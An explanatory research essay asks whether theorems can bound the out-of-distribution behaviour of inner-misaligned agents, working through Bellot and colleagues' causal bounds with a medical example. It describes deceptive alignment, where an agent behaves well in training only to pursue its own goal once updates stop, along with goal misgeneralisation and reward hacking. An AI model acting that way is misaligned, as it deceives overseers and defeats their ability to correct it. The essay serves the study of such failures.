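# Can the behaviour of an approximately inner-aligned agent be bounded outside its training distribution?

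## What approximate inner alignment means and what a bound must show

Inner alignment is the problem of making a trained machine-learning system pursue the objective that its designers used to train it. The problem arises because designers choose a numerical measure of success instead of writing the system's behaviour directly. A learning algorithm then adjusts the system's parameters, often billions of numbers, until the system scores well in a set of training situations. The result is a policy, which is a rule stored in the parameters that turns inputs into actions. A policy may act as though it had an objective of its own, and that objective may only resemble the designers' objective. Such a system can do well throughout training and then behave differently in a situation that training did not cover. Researchers disagree about whether a theorem could bound its behaviour there, and about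 what assumptions the proof would need.

### Intended objective, policy and inner objective

The intended objective, $Y$, is the utility that the designers want to maximise and can observe during training. The inner objective, $Y^*$, is the utility that the trained agent actually pursues. Inner alignment takes $Y$ as given. Whether $Y$ is a good statement of what the designers care about is a separate problem, called outer alignment.

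*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) drew the distinction for systems that search internally through possible plans or outputs for those that score highly on an objective represented inside the system. It called such a system a mesa-optimiser and its objective the mesa-objective. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a human designed it to, but it is not a mesa-optimiser because it runs no search. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) attributes an objective and a world model (a representation of how the environment responds to actions and changes) to an agent solely because the two together fit the agent's behaviour, and makes no claim about its internal workings.

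Training ties the two objectives together only loosely. In symbols close to those of Hubinger and colleagues:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\,[Y(\pi_\theta)], \qquad \text{where } \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\,[Y^*(\pi \mid \theta)].$$

Here $\theta$ are the parameters and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy they produce. The learning algorithm keeps the parameters whose policy scores best on $Y$, while the policy is the one that scores best on the inner objective $Y^*$. The formula does not compare $Y^*$ with $Y$ directly; the inner objective affects training only through the actions it leads to.

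A standard example is an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red. Reaching a door and reaching something red earn the same score in every training maze. In a maze with blue doors and some red furniture, the agent may walk to a door or to the furniture. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls the underlying condition goal-environment ambiguity. It holds when two objectives have exactly the same optimal policies under every training distribution, so a perfect training record is equally good evidence for both.

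More informative training data do not always help select an agent with the intended goal. Suppose that pressing a button always turns on a lamp after ten seconds, that nothing else turns it on, and that the designers reward light. The delay shows that the reward is for the light and not the press, because the reward arrives with the light. But an agent that wants button presses and an agent that wants light both press as often as they can, so a process that selects agents by their output will keep either one.

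### Ways of being nearly aligned

Hubinger and colleagues call an agent pseudo-aligned when its objective agrees with the intended one on the training data but not on all the data it may encounter later. They divide pseudo-alignment into three kinds.

In proxy alignment, the agent has learned to optimise something that correlates with the intended objective in training. A robot that maximises how often it sweeps a dusty floor cleans floors as a side effect, until it discovers that it can scatter the dust and sweep again. A robot that maximises the dust in its vacuum bag cleans floors as a means of filling the bag, until it discovers that it can use soil from a potted plant instead. More generally, some factor $X$ in the training environment causes both objectives to increase, so an agent that pursues one through $X$ also serves the other.

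Approximate alignment, in the 2019 sense, is narrower. The two objectives are nearly the same function and differ only because the network cannot represent the intended one exactly. In suboptimality alignment, the agent has a bad objective but behaves well because it makes a mistake. The example is a robot that aims to minimise the total amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. It would do its job worse if it learned that the dirt still exists.

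Deceptive alignment is the case in which an agent with a different objective behaves well in training because doing so serves that objective later. According to Hubinger and colleagues, the agent's objective must extend beyond the next parameter update, and the agent must have some model of what training selects for and expect the threat of modification to end. In their toy version, an agent plays five episodes, and parameter updates follow only the first two. The designers want it to go to corner A, but its own objective counts visits to corner B. If it goes to B in the first episode, training rewrites its objective and it visits B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes, it can go to B in the remaining three. They classify this as a form of proxy alignment, since good behaviour is a means to the agent's end. However, the training record is hard to extrapolate from in this case,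 because the agent's good behaviour depended on training still being under way.

Bellot and colleagues cite the 2019 paper for the phrase "approximate inner alignment", but their usage is much nearer to what that paper calls proxy alignment than to what it calls approximate alignment. They describe an agent that has internalised a proxy $Y^*$, which reflects properties correlated with the observed utility $Y$ but distinct from it. This looser usage is now the relevant one for bounds, so approximate inner alignment here covers any case in which the inner objective is related to the intended objective but not identical to it.

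The difference matters because a bound would be easy to prove in the narrow sense. Suppose that $Y$ and $Y^*$ differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every possible outcome. An agent that maximises expected $Y^*$ then falls short of the best achievable expected $Y$ by at most $2\varepsilon$, in any environment whose workings it predicts correctly. Its choice has at least as high an expected $Y^*$ as the choice that is best for $Y$, and replacing $Y^*$ with $Y$ changes the expected value of each choice by at most $\varepsilon$. This argument doesn't work if $Y$ and $Y^*$ are only correlated in training. The dust-collecting robot may still endanger the potted plant even if its objective correlates almost perfectly with cleanliness in every training room.

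### Why an exact match is unlikely

One might hope that enough training would close the gap. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, use a standard decomposition from statistical learning theory to argue that it will not. Let $L$ be the average loss over the situations that the system will really face. The trained system $\hat f$ falls short of the best possible function $f^*$ by

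$$L(\hat f)-L(f^*) = \underbrace{L(\hat f)-L(\tilde f)}_{\text{optimisation}} + \underbrace{L(\tilde f)-L(f_\Theta)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{L(f_\Theta)-L(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}.$$

Approximation error comes from the finite size of the model. $f_\Theta$ is the best function that the chosen network can represent, and the network may be unable to represent $f^*$. Estimation error comes from finite and biased data, since $\tilde f$ is the network that does best on the training sample rather than in the world. Optimisation error comes from limited computing power, because the algorithm stops at some $\hat f$ short of $\tilde f$, often on purpose. Maier and colleagues hold that all three are positive in practice, but the optimisation term can be negative, because stopping early can yield a system that does better in the world than the exact minimiser of training loss. The total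 error is still never negative, and it would be zero only by remarkable luck.

The decomposition shows only that the trained policy is imperfect, though, and an agent with exactly the right objective can also make mistakes. Inferring a different objective from an imperfect policy needs further argument, which Hubinger and colleagues partly supply for each source of error. A network too small to represent $Y$ can be at best approximately aligned. With finite data, many objectives fit equally well, and most of them are proxies. Their third argument, which they present as informal, is that a search that improves a network by small local changes may reach a proxy before the intended objective, because an agent pursuing the intended objective must model both how its actions affect the proxy and how the proxy affects $Y$. Estimation error is the most harmful of the three, as Maier and colleagues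 also argue, because it changes the target of learning itself, and far more functions fit a finite sample than fit the world.

### New situations, interventions and regret

A situation is out of distribution when its probabilities or its causal mechanisms differ from those of training. Systems fail there in two ways. The first is that they stop working. In an example from *Alignment via Generalization* (2026), a cow detector trained on cows in grassy fields may miss a cow standing on sand. The second is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent that did well in training competently pursues an unintended goal in new situations. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations, including a video-game agent that ran skilfully past the coin it had been trained to collect. They consider this failure potentially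 more dangerous because a competent agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, while an incompetent one can only cause accidents. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, add that the usual remedy can make this failure worse. If an agent plans with a learned model of the environment and a biased learned model of reward, improving its model of the environment makes it plan better towards the wrong goal.

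Proving anything about new situations requires a precise account of how they can differ from old ones. Bellot and colleagues use structural causal models for this. A structural causal model has an equation for each variable, giving it as a function of its causes and unobserved noise, and a probability distribution for the noise. No variable can be a direct or indirect cause of itself. An intervention, written do(z), replaces the mechanism that normally determines a variable $Z$ with the fixed value $z$ and leaves the other equations unchanged.

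Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, illustrates the idea with smoke and fire. As an example with invented numbers, suppose there is a fire on one day in a hundred, and smoke appears whenever there is a fire and also, because of burnt toast, on one in a hundred of the remaining days. Someone who observes smoke should put the probability of fire at about one half. Running a smoke machine every day, which is the intervention do(smoke = 1), produces smoke every day but leaves the daily probability of fire at one in a hundred. An agent that had learned only the correlation would put that probability at about one half and call the fire brigade every day.

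Painting the doors blue is an intervention of the same sort. In the training mazes, the mechanism that set a door's colour always produced red, and an agent's behaviour there need not show which of its effects the agent values. Interventions are only one kind of shift. A new environment may also replace a mechanism with one nobody has described, or keep every mechanism but change how often each kind of situation occurs. A theorem that holds for one kind of shift can fail for another.

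The usual measure of how badly things go is regret, the shortfall of a policy's expected return from the best achievable return, where return means accumulated reward. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, write it as

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V$ is expected return under the intended objective and $\theta$ now labels a particular environment, such as one maze layout. Return to the mazes, with a reward of 1 for reaching the door and 0 otherwise, and let one training maze in a thousand have a blue door and a red chair. An agent that always goes to the red object has an average regret of 0.001 in training, which most engineers would accept. If nine in ten mazes are like that after deployment, its regret is 0.9. The policy is the same in both cases.

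### What a useful bound must deliver

Hubinger and colleagues hoped in 2019 that better measures of alignment might someday permit "provable guarantees" about how closely an agent's objective follows the intended one. A guarantee about the agent's behaviour would be just as useful to someone deciding whether to deploy it. Such a guarantee could limit actions, by showing that the agent will not choose a certain option in a certain situation, or limit losses, by capping regret. Limits on actions are useful only where the designers know which actions are dangerous, and a cap on average regret can still allow a rare disaster.

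The bound must also be computable before deployment, from training records and whatever the designers know about the coming change. It therefore can't depend on the value of $Y^*$ in the new environment, which nobody has. Its assumptions must also be checkable. The $2\varepsilon$ argument doesn't meet this requirement because it assumes that the two objectives agree closely on every outcome, including those that training never produced. The bound must also be tighter than one that holds for any agent. For example, if returns lie between 0 and 1, a regret bound of 1 is uninformative because it holds for every agent.

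It is also unclear how small a loss is small enough. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that the semi-formal definition of goal misgeneralisation in the 2022 literature makes "goal-directed" precise but leaves "low reward" undefined. A bound has to specify the loss it excludes and the standard against which it measures that loss.

Researchers have taken four views on whether such a bound is possible. Bellot and colleagues hold that behaviour outside the training distribution "could be bounded in principle" in sufficiently constrained settings, given an assumed statistical link between $Y$ and $Y^*$. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues, more pessimistically, that past behaviour cannot establish whether a bound holds, because agents with different objectives can leave the same finite record. One of Bellot and colleagues' own theorems lends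 support to this view. Abdel Sadek and colleagues would change the training so that any policy close enough to optimal must also do well on the intended objective after deployment. Others would leave the inner objective as it is and limit the agent's actions, either by checking them against an explicit world model or by having the agent ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar.

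## Bounding an agent's choices from past behaviour when its objective is known

An agent's choices are easiest to bound when its inner objective matches the intended objective exactly, so that $Y^* = Y$. Even then, an observer may be unable to predict what the agent will do in a new situation, because its choice depends on what it expects each decision to lead to there, and its behaviour in training may not reveal those expectations. Bellot and colleagues worked out how much that behaviour does reveal. Their result for agents that pursue a proxy is a looser version of the same calculation.

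### What the observer must assume

The calculation involves two structural causal models, one describing the real training environment and the other, $\widehat M$, describing the agent's world model. Both contain the same variables: the agent's decision $D$, the context $C$ (everything the agent sees before it decides), the utility $Y$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and any other relevant variables. The agent acts as though it had picked the policy with the highest expected $Y$ under $\widehat M$. The observer doesn't know the equations of either model. The world model need only be a description that fits the agent's behaviour, although Richens, Everitt and Abel (2025) prove in *General agents need world models* that sufficiently general agents must have learned a predictive model of their environment.

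The main assumption is grounding. An agent is grounded in the training environment if its world model correctly predicts the effects of every decision there:

$$\widehat P_d(V) = P_d(V)\quad\text{for every decision } d.$$

$V$ stands for all the variables together, $P_d$ for their true joint distribution when the agent takes decision $d$, and $\widehat P_d$ for the distribution that the agent's model predicts. Bellot and colleagues think it may be reasonable to assume that an agent is grounded if it learned by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward) in the environment that $P_d$ describes. On their conference poster they call this assumption "competence", but it is stronger than the word suggests. A grounded agent knows the probability of every outcome of every decision, including decisions it hardly ever takes, whereas an agent can do well in training by knowing only which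 decision is best in each context.

The observer has to know $P_d$ for every decision too, and the training record shows only what happened under the agent's actual policy $\pi$. This gap is easy to close. The policy depends on nothing but the context, and the observer sees the context as well. Among cases with the same context, then, the agent's choice of decision is a matter of chance and carries no hidden information about the case. The observer can therefore compute

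$$P_d(y, c) = P_\pi(y \mid d, c)\,P_\pi(c).$$

The formula fails if the agent never took decision $d$ in context $c$. Bellot and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that every combination of values has positive probability in training. This assumption rules out a fully deterministic policy, but it may fit an agent that explores before settling on a course of action.

The shift is an intervention, do(z), which holds a variable $Z$ at the value $z$, and the agent is told about it in advance. The advance notice matters because an agent that didn't know about the change would go on choosing as it did in training, and the observer could compute those choices from $P_d$. An informed agent instead predicts the change's effects, using parts of its world model that training never tested.

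The causal models contain no feedback loops, so the bounds may be unreliable for systems in which feedback is important. The theorems also assume unlimited data and do not account for sampling error. The framework does not cover agents with a fixed rule against certain actions, whatever their expected utility, because such agents are not expected-utility maximisers in the required sense.

### The preference gap and a medical example

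The preference gap between two decisions $d$ and $d'$ is the difference in their expected utility according to the agent's own world model, once the change has taken effect:

$$\Delta_{d>d'} = \mathbb{E}_{\widehat M}[Y \mid do(z,d), c] - \mathbb{E}_{\widehat M}[Y \mid do(z,d'), c].$$

If the gap is positive, the agent prefers $d$ to $d'$ in context $c$. The observer can't calculate the gap, because many world models are compatible with the same training data and they give different values for it. But the observer can look for the smallest value among those models. If that value is positive for some alternative $d$, the observer can rule out $d'$. Bellot and colleagues call an agent weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one of its decisions, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Ruling out a single decision may be enough for designers, if it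 is the dangerous one.

Their running example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments, decision 0 and decision 1. $Y = 1$ means the patient ends up healthy. $Z$ records the patient's blood pressure as one of two values. The patients come in five equally common types, which differ in traits such as general health and attitudes to treatment, and neither the AI system nor the observer can see a patient's type. The hospital now plans to use the system on patients who also take a second drug, which fixes $Z$ at 1. The left half of the table gives the training data. The right half gives the outcomes that two world models predict for patients taking the second drug.

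| Type | Z in training | Y in training, decision 0 | Y in training, decision 1 | Model A with the drug, decision 0 | Model A with the drug, decision 1 | Model B with the drug, decision 0 | Model B with the drug, decision 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
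| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

Both models reproduce the training data exactly, so an agent with either one is grounded. Under both, decision 1 is the better choice in training, where it cures 60% of patients and decision 0 cures 40%. With the drug, an agent with model A expects 0.8 from decision 1 and 0.2 from decision 0, so it still chooses decision 1. An agent with model B expects 0.4 from decision 1 and 0.8 from decision 0, so it switches to decision 0. The observer could not find out which agent the hospital has by collecting more training data of the same kind.

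The two models make the same predictions for types 1 and 4, because those patients already had $Z = 1$ and the drug changes nothing for them. The models differ only for types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has observed with $Z = 1$.

### Theorem 1 and its proof

Theorem 1 generalises this observation. Let $\mu_d = \mathbb{E}_{P_d}[Y \mid c, z]$ be the average utility in training of decision $d$ among cases with context $c$ and $Z = z$. Let $s_d = P_d(c,z)$ be the share of training cases that fit this description, and let $u_d = 1 - P_d(z)$ be the share in which $Z$ had some other value. Then define a lower and an upper limit:

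$$L_d = \frac{\mu_d\,s_d}{s_d + u_d}, \qquad H_d = \frac{\mu_d\,s_d + u_d}{s_d + u_d}.$$

For a grounded agent and a shift do(z), the observer can rule out $d'$ in context $c$ if and only if some other decision $d$ has $L_d > H_{d'}$. Every quantity in the test comes from the training record.

The proof starts by writing the agent's expected utility as a ratio. Let $Y_z$ and $C_z$ be the values that utility and context would take with $Z$ held at $z$. Then

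$$\mathbb{E}_{\widehat M}[Y \mid do(z,d), c] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\widehat P_d}[\,Y_z \cdot \mathbb{1}(C_z = c)\,]}{\widehat P_d(C_z = c)},$$

where $\mathbb{1}(C_z = c)$ is 1 if the case ends up in context $c$ and 0 otherwise. The numerator collects the utility of all such cases, and the denominator is their share of the population. Context appears here as something that could change because the intervention may alter what the agent sees.

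We next split the population by the value $Z$ would have had without the intervention. Where $Z$ would have been $z$ anyway, holding it there has no effect, so these cases behave as they did in training. They contribute $\mu_d s_d$ to the numerator and $s_d$ to the denominator. Both quantities are defined by the agent's model, but grounding lets the observer obtain them from the data.

The other cases make up a share $u_d$ of the population, and the data contain nothing about how they respond when $Z = z$. The ratio takes its smallest value, $L_d$, if they all end up in context $c$ with utility 0, which adds $u_d$ to the denominator and nothing to the numerator. It takes its largest value, $H_d$, if they all end up in context $c$ with utility 1. The gap $\Delta_{d>d'}$ is therefore at least $L_d - H_{d'}$, and if this lower bound is positive, the agent will not choose $d'$.

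This proves the "if" half. The "only if" half requires a world model that the agent could have and that attains the worst case, and Bellot and colleagues construct one. In this model, the equations for context and utility depend on whether the actual value of $Z$ matches the value that its usual mechanism would have produced. If the values match, the equations reproduce the training data; if they differ, the context is $c$, the utility of $d$ is 0 and the utility of $d'$ is 1. The values always match in training because nothing interferes with the mechanism, so the model fits the data perfectly. Under do(z), they differ in exactly the cases that nobody has observed, and the gap falls to $L_d - H_{d'}$. The bound is therefore tight, and no analysis of the same data could improve it without a further assumption. The construction also works with many decisions, because one model can give utility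 1 to $d'$ and utility 0 to all its rivals in the unobserved cases. If no rival passes the test, $d'$ is then at least tied for best in that model.

In the medical example, the agent receives no information about individual patients, so all patients are treated as being in the same context and $P(c,z) = P(z) = 0.4$. Among training patients with $Z = 1$, decision 1 cured everyone and decision 0 cured half. So $L_1 = 0.4$ and $H_0 = 0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.6 = 0.8$, and the smallest possible gap in favour of decision 1 is $-0.4$. The expected utilities in model B are also 0.4 for decision 1 and 0.8 for decision 0, so model B is a worst case for decision 1. Similarly, $L_0 = 0.2$ and $H_1 = 1$, so the smallest possible gap in favour of decision 0 is $-0.8$. Neither gap is positive, so the observer cannot rule out either treatment. The data narrow the range a little, since without them either gap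 could be as low as $-1$.

### A simpler form of the test

Often the decision has no influence on the context or on $Z$. A doctor's choice of treatment, for instance, doesn't affect a blood pressure reading from the day before. The probabilities $P(c,z)$ and $P(z)$ are then the same for both decisions, so $L_d$ and $H_{d'}$ have the same denominator. That denominator is positive and can be dropped, which leaves

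$$P(c,z)\,(\mu_d - \mu_{d'}) > 1 - P(z).$$

The left side is the observed advantage of $d$, weighted by how often training produced the relevant situation. The right side is the share of cases for which training provided no evidence. The observer can rule out $d'$ only if the left side exceeds the right. In the medical example, the left side is $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$ and the right side is 0.6. The denominator is 1 in this case, so the difference is the $-0.4$ found above.

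Since $\mu_d - \mu_{d'}$ is at most 1 and $P(c,z)$ is at most $P(z)$, the inequality can hold only if $P(z)$ is greater than one half. So when the decision does not affect these probabilities, an observer with data from one environment can rule out a decision only if the intervention sets $Z$ to the value it already had in most training cases. The inequality is even harder to satisfy in rare contexts, where $P(c,z)$ is small. Suppose that 80% of the training patients had $Z = 1$ instead of 40%, with the same cure rates among them. The left side would be $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$ and the right side 0.2, so the observer could rule out decision 0, and the gap would be at least 0.2. But the drug would then change the blood pressure of only one patient in five.

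The observer can rule out a decision $d'$ only if it yields less expected $Y$ than some alternative after the change. This is because the real environment is one of the causal models that fit the training data, so the smallest gap over all such models is no larger than the real one. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't help designers who fear an action that scores well on $Y$, however dangerous the action is.

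The same reasoning bounds the agent's regret, even when the observer can't predict its choice. In the medical example, an agent that takes decision 1 with the drug loses at most 0.4 compared with decision 0, whatever the drug's real effects. An agent that takes decision 0 could lose up to 0.8. If the true environment were model A and the agent's world model were model B, the agent would choose decision 0 and lose 0.6, even though it has the right objective and understands its training environment perfectly.

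### The origin of the method in causal inference

Statisticians developed this kind of argument to study the effects of treatments and policies. Bellot and colleagues trace it to work by James Robins in 1989 and by Manski (1990), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*. The original question was how much one can learn about a treatment from data in which people were not assigned to it at random. Let $T = 1$ if a person took the treatment, and let $Y_1$ be the outcome that the person has, or would have had, with it. *Mostly Unidentified?* (2019), an econometrics blog post, sets out the decomposition:

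$$\mathbb{E}[Y_1] = \mathbb{E}[Y_1 \mid T=1]\,P(T=1) + \mathbb{E}[Y_1 \mid T=0]\,P(T=0).$$

We can learn everything on the right from data except $\mathbb{E}[Y_1 \mid T=0]$, the average outcome that untreated people would have had with treatment. If outcomes lie between 0 and 1, this average does too, and substituting 0 and then 1 gives a lower and an upper bound on $\mathbb{E}[Y_1]$. In Theorem 1, the variable $Z$ corresponds to the treatment, and the patients who did not have $Z = z$ in training correspond to the untreated. The idea of tightness comes from the same literature, where tight bounds are usually called "sharp". Yasenov defines a bound as sharp if every value inside it is attainable under some process consistent with the data and the assumptions. Biostatisticians also substitute extreme values when patients' outcomes are missing from a study. For example, the bounds in *Bounding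 causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* are sharp because the missing outcomes might all have been the extreme ones.

Unlike Manski's bounds on the effect of a treatment, $\mathbb{E}[Y_1 - Y_0]$, the bounds on an agent's preference gap can become arbitrarily narrow. When outcomes lie between 0 and 1, Manski's bounds always have a width of 1, because each person is missing one of the two outcomes. They always include zero, so the data alone never show whether the treatment helps or harms. *Introduction to Partial Identification* gives a job training example in which bounds of this width are useless for policy. With no context to consider and a decision that doesn't affect $Z$, the bounds on the preference gap have a width of $2(1 - P(z))$. This is 1.2 in the medical example, where the gap in favour of decision 1 lies between $-0.4$ and 0.8. The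 width shrinks towards zero as $P(z)$ approaches 1, because the training data give the effects of both decisions on all patients who already had $Z = z$.

In medicine, researchers usually get informative bounds by adding an assumption. *Sensitivity analysis for causality in observational studies for regulatory science* gives the example of right heart catheterisation, a diagnostic procedure for patients in intensive care. Earlier studies assumed that there were no unmeasured differences between patients who had the procedure and those who did not, and found that it increased deaths within 30 days. Bhattacharya and colleagues allowed for any such differences and found either no effect or a protective one. They assumed instead that some other variable affected who had the procedure and had no other connection with survival. Extra data or assumptions can similarly narrow the bounds on an agent's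 preferences.

### Training in several environments

The extra data might come from experiments. Suppose that do(z) will fix several variables at once and that the agent has also trained in environments where experimenters had fixed some of them. In environment $i$ they had set a subset $R_i$ to the values $r_i$ that it will have after the change. If the agent is grounded in every one of these environments, the observer can calculate lower and upper limits from each, using the data from that environment and treating only the remaining variables as uncertain. Write these limits as $L_d^{(i)}$ and $H_d^{(i)}$. By Theorem 2, the observer can rule out $d'$ if, for some alternative $d$,

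$$\max_{i,j}\,\big(L_d^{(i)} - H_{d'}^{(j)}\big) > 0.$$

The best lower limit for $d$ and the best upper limit for $d'$ may come from different environments. Bellot and colleagues prove that the bound combining them is never weaker than the bound from the unaltered environment alone. Cases in which all the variables would have taken the values $z$ without intervention still have those values in the experiment, and the experimenters add other cases by setting the missing values, so the unobserved share cannot rise. If an experiment fixes every variable in $Z$, the unobserved share is zero and the observer knows the gap exactly, but the situation is then no longer new to the agent.

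Bellot and colleagues state Theorem 2 as an "if and only if", but the second half does not hold in general. They construct a worst-case model for only two environments, and with three the observer can sometimes do better than the formula. For example, suppose a change will give every patient both normal blood pressure and a normal heart rate. In the unaltered environment, 40% of patients have only normal blood pressure, 40% have only a normal heart rate, and nearly all the rest have neither. One experiment corrects blood pressure, so the patients who already had a normal heart rate now have both. Decision 1 cures all of them and decision 0 cures none. A second experiment corrects heart rate, and the patients who already had normal blood pressure respond the same way.

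Either experiment gives a lower limit of 0.4 for decision 1 and an upper limit of 0.6 for decision 0. The formula then gives $-0.2$, which doesn't rule out decision 0, but the observer can rule it out by combining the experiments. Hardly anyone had both normal readings at first, so the two experiments must have revealed the responses of two different groups of patients, who together make up about 80% of the population. After the change, decision 1 will cure at least 80% and decision 0 at most 20%, so the gap is at least about 0.6. The formula's error is on the safe side, because the agent will still avoid any decision that passes the test in Theorem 2.

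### Knowing more about the agent's world model

The observer might instead know something about the structure of the agent's model. In both model A and model B, a patient's hidden type influences blood pressure and response to treatment. Suppose the observer knew that the agent's model had no such hidden common cause. The agent would then expect patients given a blood pressure of $Z = 1$ to respond to treatment in the same way as patients who already had it. It would expect decision 1 to cure every patient and decision 0 to cure half, as they did among training patients with $Z = 1$. The gap between the expected cure rates would be exactly 0.5, and the observer could rule out decision 0 without any new data.

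Bellot and colleagues consider a milder version, in which there is no hidden common cause after accounting for an additional observed variable $W$. This gives a tighter range rather than a single number. But the assumption is about the agent's beliefs, and grounding does not guarantee it. Even if the real environment has no hidden common cause, a grounded agent might believe that there is one, because a model with a hidden common cause can fit the same training data. Bellot and colleagues suggest that designers could tell the agent about the environment's structure so that it can update its model. The observer must then also assume that the agent accepts what it is told.

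### Agents that are only nearly competent

Real agents will not satisfy the assumptions exactly, so Bellot and colleagues also consider an approximately grounded agent, whose predictions about the training environment may differ from the truth by up to some amount $\delta$. The observer must then find the worst case over all predictions within that distance and all models that fit them. In the medical example, they set $\delta = 0.1$, measured by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. They sample many nearby distributions and take the lowest result, which gives $-0.55$ and $-0.88$ in place of $-0.4$ and $-0.8$. But sampling can miss the worst case. Here, shifting a tenth of the probability directly to the least favourable outcome for each decision gives $-0.6$ and $-0.9$, so an observer who relied on the sampled values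 would be slightly overconfident.

An agent may also fail to choose the best decision by its own standards, particularly when two decisions seem almost equally good. Bellot and colleagues account for this with a threshold $\lambda$, assuming that the agent reliably avoids $d'$ only if it expects some alternative to be better by more than $\lambda$. The test in Theorem 1 becomes $L_d - H_{d'} > \lambda$. The allowances for prediction error and for imperfect choice use up the same margin, which may be small. In the variant where 80% of training patients had $Z = 1$, the observer could rule out decision 0 with 0.2 to spare. An error of 0.1 in the agent's predictions for each decision is enough to reduce that margin to zero.

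## What remains of the bound when the agent pursues a proxy

If the agent pursues a proxy, the margin that covers its mistaken predictions and careless choices must also cover the difference between $Y^*$ and $Y$. How much of the bound still holds depends on the sense in which the two objectives are approximately the same. They might be close on every possible outcome, close on average over the training cases, or only correlated in training. Each of these assumptions is easier to believe than the one before it, but gives a weaker guarantee.

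### Close on every outcome

If $|Y^* - Y| \le \varepsilon$ for every outcome, an agent that pursues $Y^*$ and correctly predicts the effects of its decisions loses at most $2\varepsilon$ of expected $Y$, because replacing $Y$ with $Y^*$ changes the expected value of both its decision and the best one by at most $\varepsilon$ each. The factor of 2 is necessary. If $Y$ is $0.5-\varepsilon$ for one decision and $0.5+\varepsilon$ for the best one, while $Y^*$ is 0.5 for both, the agent is indifferent between them and may choose the worse one, losing the full $2\varepsilon$.

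An agent whose predictions are wrong in a new situation can lose more than this, but the observer can still use the assumption. Replacing $Y$ with $Y^*$ changes the preference gap between two decisions by at most $2\varepsilon$, so the observer can rule out $d'$ whenever $L_d - H_{d'} > 2\varepsilon$. In the variant of the medical example where 80% of training patients had $Z = 1$, the margin was 0.2, so the observer could still rule out decision 0 for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.1.

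But trained agents are unlikely to satisfy the assumption. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reject it for reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the reward its designers gave it and badly on what they wanted. They find that in many realistic cases the given reward and the intended one can differ by arbitrarily large amounts in some states. For example, in a traffic simulator where a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, the designers reward average speed because it usually goes with short commutes. Cars trained on that reward block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while drivers on the ramps wait indefinitely. And when $Y$ takes only the values 0 and 1, as in the medical example, any disagreement about a patient has size 1, so closeness on every outcome would mean exact alignment.

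In reward hacking, the designers know the proxy but cannot write down the true objective, whereas in inner misalignment they observe $Y$ but cannot see $Y^*$. Inequalities about an agent that maximises one function while designers judge it by another hold in both settings, but remedies for reward hacking that require access to the proxy do not carry over to inner misalignment.

### Close on average in training

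A weaker assumption is that the average of $|Y^* - Y|$ over the training cases is at most $\varepsilon$. Treat both objectives as functions of the situation $s$ and the action $a$. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the share of training cases with that situation and action, and $\nu(s,a)$ the share after deployment. If no combination becomes more than $\kappa$ times as likely, so that $\nu \le \kappa\mu$ everywhere, then

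$$\sum_{s,a} \nu(s,a)\,|Y^* - Y| \;\le\; \kappa \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\,|Y^* - Y| \;\le\; \kappa\varepsilon.$$

This condition on $\nu$ is called coverage. The average error in deployment is at most $\kappa\varepsilon$. To bound the agent's loss, training must cover both the agent's policy and the best policy, because the $2\varepsilon$ argument swaps the objectives once for each. The loss is then at most $2\kappa\varepsilon$. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) contains a bound of the same form for agents that act over many steps. It splits the regret into two terms and caps each at $K/(1-\gamma)$ times the average distance between the two rewards, where the constant $K$ corresponds to $\kappa$. The discount factor $\gamma$ sets how much the agent values later rewards. Dividing by $1-\gamma$ adds up the errors of all future steps, which multiplies the error by 100 when $\gamma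 = 0.99$.

Without coverage, an agent with a tiny average error in training can fail completely in deployment. Suppose that a customer-service agent normally answers each query, for which $Y$ and $Y^*$ are both 0.9. In one training case in 1,000, it can also close the query unanswered, for which $Y = 0$ and $Y^* = 1$, and it always does. $Y^*$ overvalues this action by 1, but the action adds only 0.001 to the average error and lowers average return by only 0.0009, so training does little to correct it. If the option is always available in deployment, the agent always takes it, and the average $Y$ falls from 0.9 to 0. The bound still holds, but with $\kappa = 1000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$ it allows an average error of 1, the whole scale.

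If training never included the action, no finite $\kappa$ exists. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) run into the same problem in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, where they search for the worst true reward consistent with a given proxy. Their constraints do not limit the true reward for any combination of situation and action that the reference policy never visits, so the reward there can be arbitrarily bad.

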